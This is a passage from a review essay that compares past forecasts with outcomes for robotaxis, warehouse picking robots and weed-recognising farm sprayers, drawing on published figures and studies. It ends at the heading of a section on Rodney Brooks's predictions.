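Brooks describes an app through which Waymo also pays people around $20 to do small jobs on the street, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He argues that the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis make money. He also doubts whether cars that need this much help should be called driverless, a question that affects how he scores his own predictions.

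A power cut across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights and exposed the weakness of remote assistance. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm before going. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that answers came late, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to park. In a statement that Brooks reprints, the company said the confirmation step dated from its early deployment and promised to send cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

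A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's helpers dealt with about 1,760 stops a day across California. If cars had requested help at only a quarter of the dark signals in December, one city would have produced a normal day's work for the whole state within hours.

### Stopped on the freeway twice

Popa reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since stopped them twice. It first stopped them in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones. Waymo filed a recall for the software in 3,871 vehicles, and freeway rides began to return in late July.

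The fix did not work. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and no car had hit anything, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

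The May pause ended, but on 19 November Waymo was again offering no freeway rides anywhere. The DMV had set no date for lifting its ban and first wanted evidence that the cars could detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The situations that took Waymo off the freeways were very similar to two that Autor had picked in 2014 as examples of what Google's car could not handle alone: an unexpected detour and a police officer directing traffic.

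### Crashes compared with human drivers

On city streets, Waymo's cars appear much safer than human drivers. In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers' crash records from the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that involved a suspected serious injury or a death.

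The authors work for the company. Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so the comparison requires an adjustment for missing records. The serious-injury figure is also based on very few crashes, so its exact size is uncertain. These problems are unlikely to fully explain differences of 80 or 90%. But the comparison covers ordinary streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. It also can't show whether the cars kill fewer people, because American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

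California's figures are more recent but harder to compare with human driving. Hubbard writes that Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, and nobody collects such a figure for human drivers.

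Tesla's evidence is much thinner. Its claim of "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles depends on what Tesla considers notable. Even if no incident of any kind had occurred, the true rate could be as high as about one every 127,000 miles, because the upper end of the usual 95% range is about 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* miles. Tesla's Austin fleet also had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026 with safety monitors in the cars, according to 刘. Two of them caused minor injuries.

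### How far off the dates were

Forecasts from the 2010s were about right on when the industry would launch its first driverless service. Ford promised a driverless ride-hailing car for 2021, and Waymo opened its service near Phoenix a few months before that year began. Urmson's five-year window from 2019 was also long enough. Individual companies did much worse against their own forecasts. Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, but Tesla didn't start public rides without monitors until January 2026, about five years after that deadline, and had around 20 cars in June.

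Service in ten cities took longer, and Waymo passed that number during 2026. It had 11 cities before the three launches of early September. No forecast in the table was specifically for ten cities. Ford's "high-volume" service for 2021 is the closest, and if that meant roughly ten cities, the date was about five years too early. Zimmer's promise required far more, since robotaxis would have had to carry most of Lyft's passengers wherever Lyft operated.

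The private car that drives itself anywhere has not arrived. Musk's 2017 date passed nine years ago, and no manufacturer sells a Level 5 car. A robotaxi company can choose its streets, keep staff on call, and withdraw from freeways when its cars cope badly with them. A private car that drives itself anywhere would have to manage on an unmapped road in snow, with no operator to decide that the trip should wait.

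### How the industry moved its dates

People in the industry have also been pushing their dates back. In the latest of three surveys by McKinsey, a consulting firm, most of their dates were one to two years later than in 2023.

| Event | Expected in the 2023 survey | Expected in the latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| City pilots of Level 4 private cars | 2030 | 2032 |
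| Viable fully autonomous trucks | 2031 | 2032 |

If the two surveys were about two years apart, the wait experts expected fell from six years to five for large-scale robotaxis and from eight to seven for trucks. It stayed at seven years for private cars.

Respondents also came to expect less automation in private cars. In 2023, 52% thought the mass market was heading for Level 3 or above, where the driver can stop watching the road for at least part of the trip. In the latest survey, 39% did. The largest group, 49%, expected the market in 2035 to centre on improved Level 2 systems. Respondents ranked high costs as the biggest obstacle, ahead of regulation and liability. They expected software development for a market-ready robotaxi system to cost more than $3 billion, and had raised their estimates for trucks by 50 to 60%.

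Litman is more optimistic about the technology than McKinsey's respondents, though he is regarded as a sceptic. He thinks Level 5 cars may be on sale in some places by the late 2020s, before the respondents expect even city pilots of private Level 4 cars. He gives late dates for widespread use mostly because people replace cars slowly. Vehicles are expensive, last a long time and face strict regulation, so new features generally take decades to spread through the fleet. He therefore expects half of all vehicles to be autonomous 15 years after half of new vehicles are.

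This argument is sound for private cars but applies less well to robotaxis, because one taxi can serve many people, whether they keep their old cars or give them up. Litman's view of the technology is also hard to prove wrong, since he allows that Level 5 may remain infeasible for decades. His 2045 date for half of new vehicles to be autonomous is more specific, but nobody can check it until then unless such cars reach that share early.

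## Warehouse robots: moving shelves, picking items, replacing pickers

Warehouses were an easier place for robots to start than public roads, but only for some of the work. They looked easier because a warehouse owner can lay a new floor, replace the shelves and keep people out, while a robotaxi company can choose its streets but cannot rebuild them. Moving goods around a building, picking single products out of mixed bins and running the whole building without people differ greatly in difficulty.

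Robots were moving goods commercially before 2012. By 2020, robots were picking mixed products in a few warehouses, but people still handle what the robots cannot, and Amazon still needs people throughout its warehouses. Dated forecasts of these developments are scarce. The clearest came from an Amazon manager, who said in 2019 that full automation was at least ten years away. It is unclear whether any roboticist ever gave a dated forecast that picking would take decades.

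### Moving the shelves

In a traditional warehouse, workers spend much of their shift walking the aisles with a list of items to collect. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, eliminated that walking by having robots bring the shelves to the workers. The stock sits on free-standing shelving units called pods. A flat, wheeled robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the storage area. The worker takes out the item shown on a screen, the robot carries the pod away, and another robot brings the next one. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million and later renamed it Amazon Robotics.

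Kiva took David Autor's first workaround, simplifying the machine's surroundings, about as far as it can go, so its robots had to interpret very little. The company stuck machine-readable codes to the floor in a grid, and each robot found its position by photographing the code beneath it. Central software tracked every robot and pod and planned routes that avoided collisions. People stayed out of the area, so nobody stepped in front of a robot. The pods all had the same kind of base, so the robots could lift them all the same way.

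Driving also tolerates small errors. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Buildings need less preparation for newer machines. Amazon's Proteus, which can work around people, carries up to 400 kilograms at about 4 kilometres an hour. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre, outside Toronto, with robots. The centre handles nearly half of the company's national online sales.

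Amazon had deployed more than a million robots by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. Rivière and Denain note that most of them have limited autonomy. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much of the picking work machines can do.

### From a picture to a grasp

Kiva's system still needed a person to pick items from each pod, because a pod held many different products. A picking robot has to find the right one, decide where to touch it, and remove it without damaging it or pulling out other items. A small child could do most of this, which makes it a good example of Moravec's paradox.

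Amazon set up a contest to encourage research on the problem. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, describe the trouble that 25 ordinary products caused:

- A box of crackers would not come out of its bin unless the robot tilted it first.
- Most sensors could not properly detect a pencil cup made of black wire mesh.
- A paperback could fall open when a suction cup lifted it by the cover, and then hit the shelf.
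- The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag and sometimes without one, which made a dramatic difference to whether robots could recognise it.

The robot that won the first contest, built by the RBO team at the Technical University of Berlin, used a depth camera to record the colour and distance of each visible point. Its software used colour, edges and height to estimate which points belonged to the target item, then fitted a box around those points to choose where to grasp. The arm then pushed a suction cup against the item until a pressure sensor registered contact.

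An early mistake in this process can make later steps fail. If the software counts part of a neighbouring packet as part of the item, the bounding box will be in the wrong place, and the suction cup may land on the gap between the two.

Suction made the last step easier because a suction cup needs only one patch of surface. Fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides, so they need careful alignment and some free space around it. Many teams used an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which keeps pulling air and can hold an item even if the seal leaks. Eight of the 13 teams that scored points used suction, including the top three. But suction works badly on wire mesh and foam balls, and it gives the robot little control over how the object turns.

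When Correll and colleagues surveyed the teams afterwards, the teams ranked perception as the hardest part and grasping a close second. The winning team's robot used sensors to correct its movements as it went, rather than motion planning, in which software works out a collision-free path for the arm in advance. Many other teams said they wanted to add more of this sensor feedback.

### Amazon's contests, 2015 to 2017

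The contests became harder each year, so the winners' results are only roughly comparable.

| Contest | Task | Winner | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Seattle | Pick 12 listed items from a shelf in 20 minutes | RBO, Technical University of Berlin | 10 right items, 1 wrong one |
| 2016, Leipzig | Pick 12 items from more cluttered bins; in a separate round, put items onto the shelf | Team Delft, Netherlands | 9 of 12 picked, the first after 30 seconds |
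| 2017, Nagoya | Store items and then pick from them, with half the items new to the teams | Australian Centre for Robotic Vision | 14 of 16 stored and 9 of 9 picked in 27 minutes |

RBO picked ten items in 20 minutes, a rate of 30 an hour, while a person at a Kiva station can pick several hundred an hour. All 26 teams together picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, and about half the teams scored nothing. The teams also took seven wrong items, about one in six of those they removed, and dropped four.

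The average picking score of the ten best teams rose 38% in 2016, although the bins were more cluttered, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Delft and the Japanese company PFN tied for first in picking with 105 points, and Delft won because its first pick took 30 seconds, compared with 67 for PFN.

The 2017 contest tested whether robots could handle unfamiliar items, which matters more in a real warehouse because new products arrive constantly. Teams saw half of the items less than an hour before their run, so they could not spend months tuning their software to them. The winning robot still stored or picked 23 of 25 items, at about 51 an hour.

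The rules of these demonstrations made the task easier than work in a warehouse, which has to ship whatever the customer orders. In 2015 the teams knew all 25 products in advance, and if a product came in two versions, they could choose which one their robot would handle. Nearly all the teams also programmed their robots to choose which items to attempt first, based on difficulty and past success.

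Correll and colleagues concluded that the technology was mature enough to "explore automating simple warehouse tasks", and expressed hope that robots could "someday" make warehouses more efficient. They gave no date, so nobody can score their forecast, but their caution looks reasonable. By January 2020 a robot from the companies Covariant and Knapp was picking mixed electrical goods in a warehouse near Berlin, but Amazon did not introduce a picking robot for its own mixed pods until ten years after the first contest.

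### Vulcan and Blue Jay

That robot was Vulcan, which Amazon presented in May 2025. It takes items out of pods and puts others in, sensing force to adjust its grip. Rivière and Denain write that it handles books, bottles and fragile goods such as a bag of sweets, at close to human speed on each operation. It works in an area without people and has a very limited range of movement. If it cannot handle an item, it calls for a person.

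Rivière and Denain describe such calls as rare. Amazon said at the launch that Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the item types the company stocks. Both can be true if Amazon mostly gives Vulcan the items that suit it and leaves the rest to people. In that case, Vulcan shares the work with human pickers and does not yet replace them.

In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted robot with several arms, designed to sort and move packages in same-day delivery centres. TechRadar reports that Amazon developed it in about a year, unusually fast for a warehouse robot, and began testing it in South Carolina. Amazon shelved it in January 2026 and moved the staff to other projects, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026).

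Amazon reportedly abandoned its Blue Jay warehouse robot because of high costs, complicated manufacturing and problems with implementation (Sen, 2026, *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*). None of these reasons means that the robot could not do the task, so its cancellation counts against forecasts of regular use but not against forecasts of feasibility. Amazon said it would reuse the core technology in other robots (TechBriefly, 2026, *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months*).

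### Epoch AI's review of what robots can do

Rivière and Denain wanted to distinguish what robots can do at work from what they can do in a video. They chose specific tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and judged the best robot for each, whatever its shape. They looked at reliability, speed, cost, and whether the robot could cope with unfamiliar objects and places. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or have a human operator, which excludes most industrial robots. They put each task in one of five classes, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", which requires commercial use with proven economic value.

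Their results for the five industrial tasks in February 2026 were:

| Task | Class | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots have plugged connectors into open ports, but none has tried the full task |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots usually take three to five times as long as a person |
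| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A humanoid worked for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a person |
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work in real warehouses |

The rating for picking looks generous. The task requires one ability to handle both fragile and heavy items, but the evidence comes from two machines. Vulcan handles the variety, but it was still officially in beta a year before the review. Stretch is fully on the market, but it only unloads cardboard boxes from containers, and an employee has to bring it to the right place. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that reliability in such warehouses is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. At 99%, a person has to step in ten times as often as at 99.9%.

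They found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, and argued that long working hours make up for this. A robot that runs 20 hours a day works two and a half times as long as a person on an eight-hour shift, so the extra hours can make up for a slowdown of only that much. If the robot takes four times as long per task, like the humanoid on the conveyor belt, it does about five hours' worth of human work a day. Vulcan and Stretch avoid this problem because they work at about human speed or faster.

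Cost is the least certain part of the review. Rivière and Denain estimate the price of a Stretch at $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years, the midpoint is $80,000 a year before maintenance. A robot at that price probably has to work more than one shift to pay for itself, so it suits a large warehouse that receives containers all day much better than a small one.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle for most robots is adapting to new objects and places, with speed a lesser one. They except some warehouses and factories, where the owner can design the building around the machine. Kiva's success depended on this advantage, which also helps explain why robotic picking reached commercial use while most household tasks stayed in the laboratory.

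### Humanoids in warehouses and car plants

A humanoid robot, by contrast, should fit into a building designed for people, but warehouses still use humanoids only on a small scale. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic crates, for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). A person moving one tote a minute would move 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year of full-time work. Digit was also moving containers, which is much easier than picking mixed products out of them.

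Some factories report better results on narrow tasks. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain highlight this example because flexible cables twist and sag, making them very hard for robots to handle.

General-purpose control was much less reliable in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's figures for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Apollo succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a more dexterous hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

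On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes camera images and instructions in words and produces a robot's movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 robots on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, succeeded 96% of the time. That is much higher than the figure from four months earlier.

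The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed each in the right container. One model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots were picking from clutter in a working factory, but the brackets were rigid parts that the developers knew in advance, so the task needed less adaptability than picking from Amazon's mixed pods. The improvement since July also partly reflects practice on this job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance rose considerably after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real line.

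Google called the trial a proof of concept. It did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The fewer the attempts, the less certain the success rate. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to above 99%. With 960 in 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. Even at 97%, the robots would fail about once every 30 attempts, while Rivière and Denain require a success rate over 99% for commercial picking. The result is strong evidence that humanoids can learn such jobs quickly, but it is of little help in predicting when factories will rely on them.

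### Amazon's "at least ten years"

In spring 2019 Scott Anderson, director of Amazon Robotics Fulfillment, told reporters he was showing round a Baltimore warehouse that technology was at least ten years away from fully automating the processing of a single order, according to Reuters' *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*. He also said people were wrong to think Amazon would soon run fully automated warehouses.

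Anderson gave spring 2029 as the earliest date for full automation and gave no latest date. Gizmodo's headline, *Fully Automated Warehouses Are a Decade Away, Amazon Says*, presented this minimum as the expected date. Full automation in 2040 would be consistent with Anderson's forecast but 11 years later than the headline implied. Anderson also had a reason to stress how much Amazon needed people, because The Verge had recently revealed that the company used an automated system to track warehouse workers' productivity and dismiss slow ones.

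In December 2026, more than seven and a half years after Anderson's statement, Amazon's warehouses still depended on people. The statement has two and a half years left to run, and so far it has held up for the kind of warehouse Anderson was talking about. It looks weaker as a claim about technology in general. In 2018 the Chinese retailer JD.com was already showing a warehouse in Shanghai where robots handled about 200,000 orders a day and four employees looked after the machines. Whether that warehouse contradicts the statement depends on which goods a warehouse has to handle and whether it can still employ maintenance staff.

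One of the obstacles was overcome sooner. The Reuters report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Dismisses Idea Automation Will Eliminate All Its Warehouse Jobs Soon*, discussed how hard it is to get a robot to take a single product from a bin without damaging others or picking up several at once. Six years later, Vulcan was doing this in Amazon's warehouses, at least for items that suited it.

Running a warehouse without people is still much harder than building a robot that picks well. Suppose each order passes through six steps, including unloading, storing, picking and packing, and machines complete each step without help 99% of the time. About 6% of orders will then need a person's help. In a warehouse that ships 100,000 orders a day, that is nearly 6,000 orders a day. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 600, which is still too many for a warehouse with no staff.

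### Warehouse jobs

After Amazon bought Kiva, its workforce grew from about 88,000 at the end of 2012 to about 1.6 million at the end of 2021. It now has roughly 1.5 million employees, most of them in hourly jobs, particularly in its fulfilment centres, according to Benzinga. These totals include offices and shops, so they are only a rough guide to warehouse employment. Still, the shelf-moving robots did not empty Amazon's warehouses of workers. The large layoffs that began in October 2025 were of office staff, and cut about 30,000 jobs, close to 10% of Amazon's corporate workforce.

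The robots changed the job by taking over the walking, which left people standing at a station and picking many more items an hour. Each order needed less labour, but Amazon's orders grew so fast that it still hired more people. Nobody knows how many it would have hired without the robots. Automation could explain why its workforce hasn't grown since 2021, but Amazon had also hired very heavily during the pandemic, so a pause was likely anyway.

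Amazon's automation team expected a larger effect. According to internal documents that The New York Times reported on in October 2025, the team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033, when Amazon hoped to sell twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view. The forecast has clear dates and numbers, but it will be hard to judge even after 2027, because doing so requires an estimate of how many people Amazon would have hired without the robots.

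## Farm robots that tell weeds from crops

A weeding machine has to find each plant as it passes, identify it as crop or weed, and spray, cut or burn only the weeds. John Deere's See & Spray sprayer can travel at 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres a second. If its cameras detect a plant one metre ahead of the nozzles, the software has about 150 milliseconds to identify it and, if it is a weed, open a valve. The cameras sit along a boom 120 feet wide, so at full speed the machine checks about 2,600 square feet of field every second.

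Living leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a simple sensor can detect plants on bare soil by comparing the two. *Weed detection to weed recognition* (Coleman, Bender and colleagues, 2022) reviews 50 years of this research. Engineers worked on such sensors in the 1970s, and farmers have used them for spot spraying since the 1990s. But the method only suits fallow fields, where every green plant is a weed. Once a crop has come up, the machine has to tell weeds from crop plants, which is harder.

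Unlike a warehouse owner, a farmer cannot control the light a robot works in. A 2002 system told sugar beet from weeds with 96% accuracy, but its developers warned that the colours it relied on changed with the strength of the sunlight. A plant's shape also changes as it grows and depends on how much water and warmth it gets.

Young plants of different species can look nearly the same. A neural network listed in *Deep learning in agriculture* (2018) was trained on 10,413 images of 22 crop and weed species, mostly at early growth stages, and had trouble with speedwell and field pansy. Trained plant consultants also make mistakes, with an error rate of 12% in a test cited by Coleman and colleagues.

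Overlapping leaves may be the worst problem, because they hide part of each plant and merge two outlines into one. In wheat with heavy overlap, a neural network tested in 2017 detected only 46.3% of the weeds.

### What experts said before deep learning

The standard account from before deep learning is a 2008 review of robotic weed control by David Slaughter, Ken Giles and Daniel Downey of the University of California, Davis. They considered recognising weeds in varied field conditions the greatest remaining challenge. Lottes, Behley and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection*, report that the review concluded that recognition software that worked in one field often failed in another, and that this was a major obstacle to selling weeding robots.

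That is a judgement of difficulty and does not predict a date. The claim that experts said weeding robots would take decades has no documented source. If anything, Slaughter sounded hopeful. In the summary of a conference talk, *Machine Vision Weed Detection for Gps-Based Weed Mapping and Real-Time Weed Control* (2005), he wrote that better cameras and faster computers gave machines the potential to map individual plants and control weeds in real time.

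An early UC Davis press release, *Computerized Tractor Takes Nighttime Aim at Weeds*, went further and told California growers they "can soon take advantage" of one of his machines. It was a cultivator that used ten pictures a second to stay centred on the crop row, and it cut everything more than a third of an inch from the crop. It had to find the row but did not have to identify weeds, so the promise was about a much easier task than telling weeds from crops.

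A 2008 forecast of "decades" would have been wrong for the main American row crops, where farmers were using See & Spray on more than a million acres by 2024. The review's diagnosis has proved much more accurate, because later systems most needed software that could cope with unfamiliar fields.

Researchers were worse at predicting which method would provide it. Coleman and colleagues write that the prevailing view in the early 2000s was that convolutional neural networks, which learn from images what to look for, worked less well than features chosen by people. This was a fair reading of the results at the time, because the networks needed far more labelled images and computing power than anyone in the field had.

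*Review of Technologies that can be Enabled by Robotics*, an Australian study of cotton farming, observed that few weeding robots had reached the market after 10 to 15 years of research, and blamed a lack of investment in development more than the difficulty of recognizing weeds. The two explanations are compatible, since investors had little reason to fund a machine that might fail on the next farm.

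### Hand-chosen features and learned ones

In the older method, a specialist chose measurements that might distinguish crop from weed, such as a leaf's colour, its length relative to its width, or the roughness of its edge. The software took these measurements for each leaf and compared them with typical values for each kind of plant. If the light changed or the crop grew, the measurements shifted and the software made mistakes.

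Slaughter and Giles had tried this with Won Suk Lee in 1999, in one of the first attempts to spray weeds selectively in a growing crop. Their tractor-mounted system used leaf shape to tell tomato seedlings from weeds. Travelling at 1.2 kilometres an hour, it correctly detected 73.1% of tomato leaves and 68.8% of weeds. See & Spray's top speed, 15 miles an hour, is 20 times faster. Early systems took 100 to 200 milliseconds to analyse each image. In 200 milliseconds, a tractor moves about 7 centimetres at 1.2 kilometres an hour but 1.3 metres at 15 miles an hour, so it could pass the weed before the software had finished.

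With a neural network, people instead label the plants in thousands of field images, and the software learns from these examples, as driving software does. Researchers first trained deep networks to identify weed leaves in 2015.

Lottes and colleagues designed their network to address the problem Slaughter had described. It labelled every pixel of an image as soil, crop or weed. It also processed five successive images along the row together, because farmers sow sugar beet at regular intervals while weeds come up anywhere. That spacing stays much the same when the light or the soil changes, so it still helps the network tell crop from weed in a new field.

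Researchers tested the network on German sugar beet fields, including one near Stuttgart after training it only on images from Bonn. Without retraining, the network found on average more than 94% of the crop and more than 91% of the weeds.

These results are not directly comparable with those from 1999. Lee's system had to act from a moving tractor, while the network was tested on recorded images. The crops also differed, and the share of weeds found does not measure how often the software mistook something else for a weed.

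Accuracy figures can hide the progress. A 2005 system using hand-chosen features classified five weed species with up to 97% accuracy, better than the 2018 network did on weeds, but its developers controlled the lighting. The important advance was that software could now do nearly as well in a field it had not been trained on.

### From lettuce to soybeans

Blue River Technology, a Californian start-up, began with thinning lettuce, a much easier job than weeding. Lettuce growers sow more seed than they need, then remove some of the seedlings so that the rest have room to grow. Blue River built a machine to find the seedlings and choose which to keep. Because most of the plants were lettuce in tidy rows, the machine could do useful work without being very good at telling species apart.

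The company then turned to weeds, releasing its first See & Spray machine in the summer of 2017, according to AgFunderNews' *John Deere Acquires ‘See & Spray’ Robotics Startup Blue River Technology*. That September Deere bought Blue River for $305 million, about three and a half times the startup's valuation at its last funding round. Fortune (2017) reported that the two companies had already worked together for about a year and a half.

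Much of the field was still at the research stage three years later. Pandey, Dakshinamurthy and Young (2020) found that some of the previous decade's work on weeding robots had not led to anything farmers could buy.

Deere introduced See & Spray commercially in 2021 and extended it in steps. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. The first version sprayed weeds in fallow fields, the task simple sensors had been doing since the 1990s.
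2. Later versions found weeds among growing corn, soybeans and cotton.
3. The second generation, for model year 2027, adds wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans. It has sharper cameras, mounted further forward so that the software sees each weed earlier, and faster processors.

Farmers can accept mistakes from the sprayer that would be unacceptable in a driverless car. They normally use it with herbicides the crop can survive, so if the software mistakes a soybean plant for a weed, it mainly wastes a little herbicide. This allowed Deere to sell the machine before it could recognize weeds almost perfectly.

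### Laser weeders

Lasers leave much less room for error, because a beam that kills weeds also kills crops. They also have to be aimed more precisely than a spray nozzle, which wets a patch of ground. A laser has to heat the growing point, the small area from which the plant makes new leaves. Coleman and colleagues warn that a narrow beam aimed at the estimated centre of a plant may miss the growing point entirely.

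Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, introduced a laser weeder in 2021 and now sells machines that tractors pull through vegetable fields. Its first tractor-pulled model covered about two acres an hour, while See & Spray at full speed would cover more than 200, not counting turns and refills. Lasers therefore make the most sense for vegetables, where growers might otherwise pay people to weed by hand, and for organic farms, which cannot use most herbicides.

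### Acres treated and herbicide saved

The only figures for total use come from Deere. In 2024, customers used the system on more than 1 million acres and saved an average of 59% on herbicide, according to John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024). In 2025, they used it on more than 5 million acres and saved nearly 50%, or about 31 million gallons of herbicide mix (John Deere, 2025). American farmers planted roughly 190 million acres of corn, soybeans and cotton that year, so the system reached less than 3% of that area even if all 5 million acres were in those crops. Daily's *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (2026) reports that use grew again in 2026 but gives no acreage.

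The saving probably fell in 2025 because there were more weeds; Deere mentioned "elevated weed pressure". The saving in any one season depends as much on the fields as on the machine. Suppose each nozzle sprays a small patch of ground whenever it contains at least one weed, and that weeds are scattered at random with an average of *d* per patch. The share of patches without weeds, and so the share of herbicide saved, is e^−*d*. With 0.7 weeds per patch the saving is 50%, and with twice as many it is 25%. Real weeds grow in clumps, which leaves more patches clear for the same average and makes the saving larger.

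Deere's 2025 figure also covers only non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already come up. Farmers use residual herbicides as well, which stay in the soil and stop new weeds from emerging, and a camera cannot find those weeds in advance. If farmers still spread residual herbicides over the whole field, the saving on all herbicides is less than 50%.

University trials have found similar savings. The weed scientist Jason Norsworthy ran a three-year trial in Arkansas soybeans, described in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025). Targeted spraying used 43 to 59% less herbicide than spraying the whole field, and at the highest sensitivity setting its results were generally comparable.

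At the lowest setting, the machine sprayed only larger weeds. This saved more herbicide in the short term, and soybean yields rose by about four bushels an acre, probably because less herbicide landed on the crop. But the small weeds it missed had grown too big to kill by the next spraying, and they produced seed. The population of Palmer amaranth, a pigweed resistant to many herbicides, grew by 280% a year. At that rate, it would be about 55 times as large after three years.

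The trial is the best evidence on what happens over several seasons, though Norsworthy used a scaled-down test machine from Blue River, mostly on small plots. The trial also shows why a recognition rate of 91% can mislead. In a field, the missed weeds can multiply and cancel the saving, even though missing 9% of the objects would be respectable in most image tests.

### Price, speed, crops and unfamiliar fields

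Whether the system pays for itself depends largely on the size of the farm. Tristen Avent, a doctoral student who works with Norsworthy, calculated that the high setting saved $30.49 an acre over a season. At that rate, a $25,000 upgrade to a comparable Deere sprayer would pay for itself after 819 acres, and a $75,000 upgrade after 2,460. The average American farm has fewer than 500 acres. Even if it grew only soybeans, it would need about two seasons to recover $25,000 and more than five to recover $75,000. Farmers may also face further costs, because Deere earns recurring revenue from its technology.

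The cheaper version, See & Spray Premium, has a single tank, which makes residual herbicides harder to apply. The farmer can either spray them only where the cameras detect weeds, which Norsworthy found less effective, or drive over the field twice. *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (Weed Science Society of America, 2026) gives similar advice after a study of a rival system, ONE SMART SPRAY, in Midwestern corn and soybeans: machines with two tanks and two booms would suit growers best, but a single tank still works well with two passes.

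Speed is now a smaller problem. The Premium model can run at about 12 miles an hour and the more expensive Ultimate at 15. Norsworthy found it hard to reach 15 without an extremely long field.

Much of the evidence comes from large corn and soybean fields, and farms with other rotations may get different results. John Wallace of Penn State University is studying the trade-off between herbicide savings and missed weeds for Pennsylvania growers, according to Temple's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns*.

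Unfamiliar fields are also still difficult for the software. Internet photo collections contain few weeds, and labelling weeds takes someone who knows plants. The public sets of weed images that Coleman and colleagues listed in 2022 each had 30,000 images or fewer, making them many times smaller than the general collections that made deep learning successful. Networks trained on sharp pictures also did badly on blurred ones, which a sprayer bouncing through dust often produces. Deere can collect images from its own machines, but it still has to gather and label new ones for each crop. It added wheat, whose leaves overlap heavily, to its supported crops only with the 2027 models.

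## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and how he scored them

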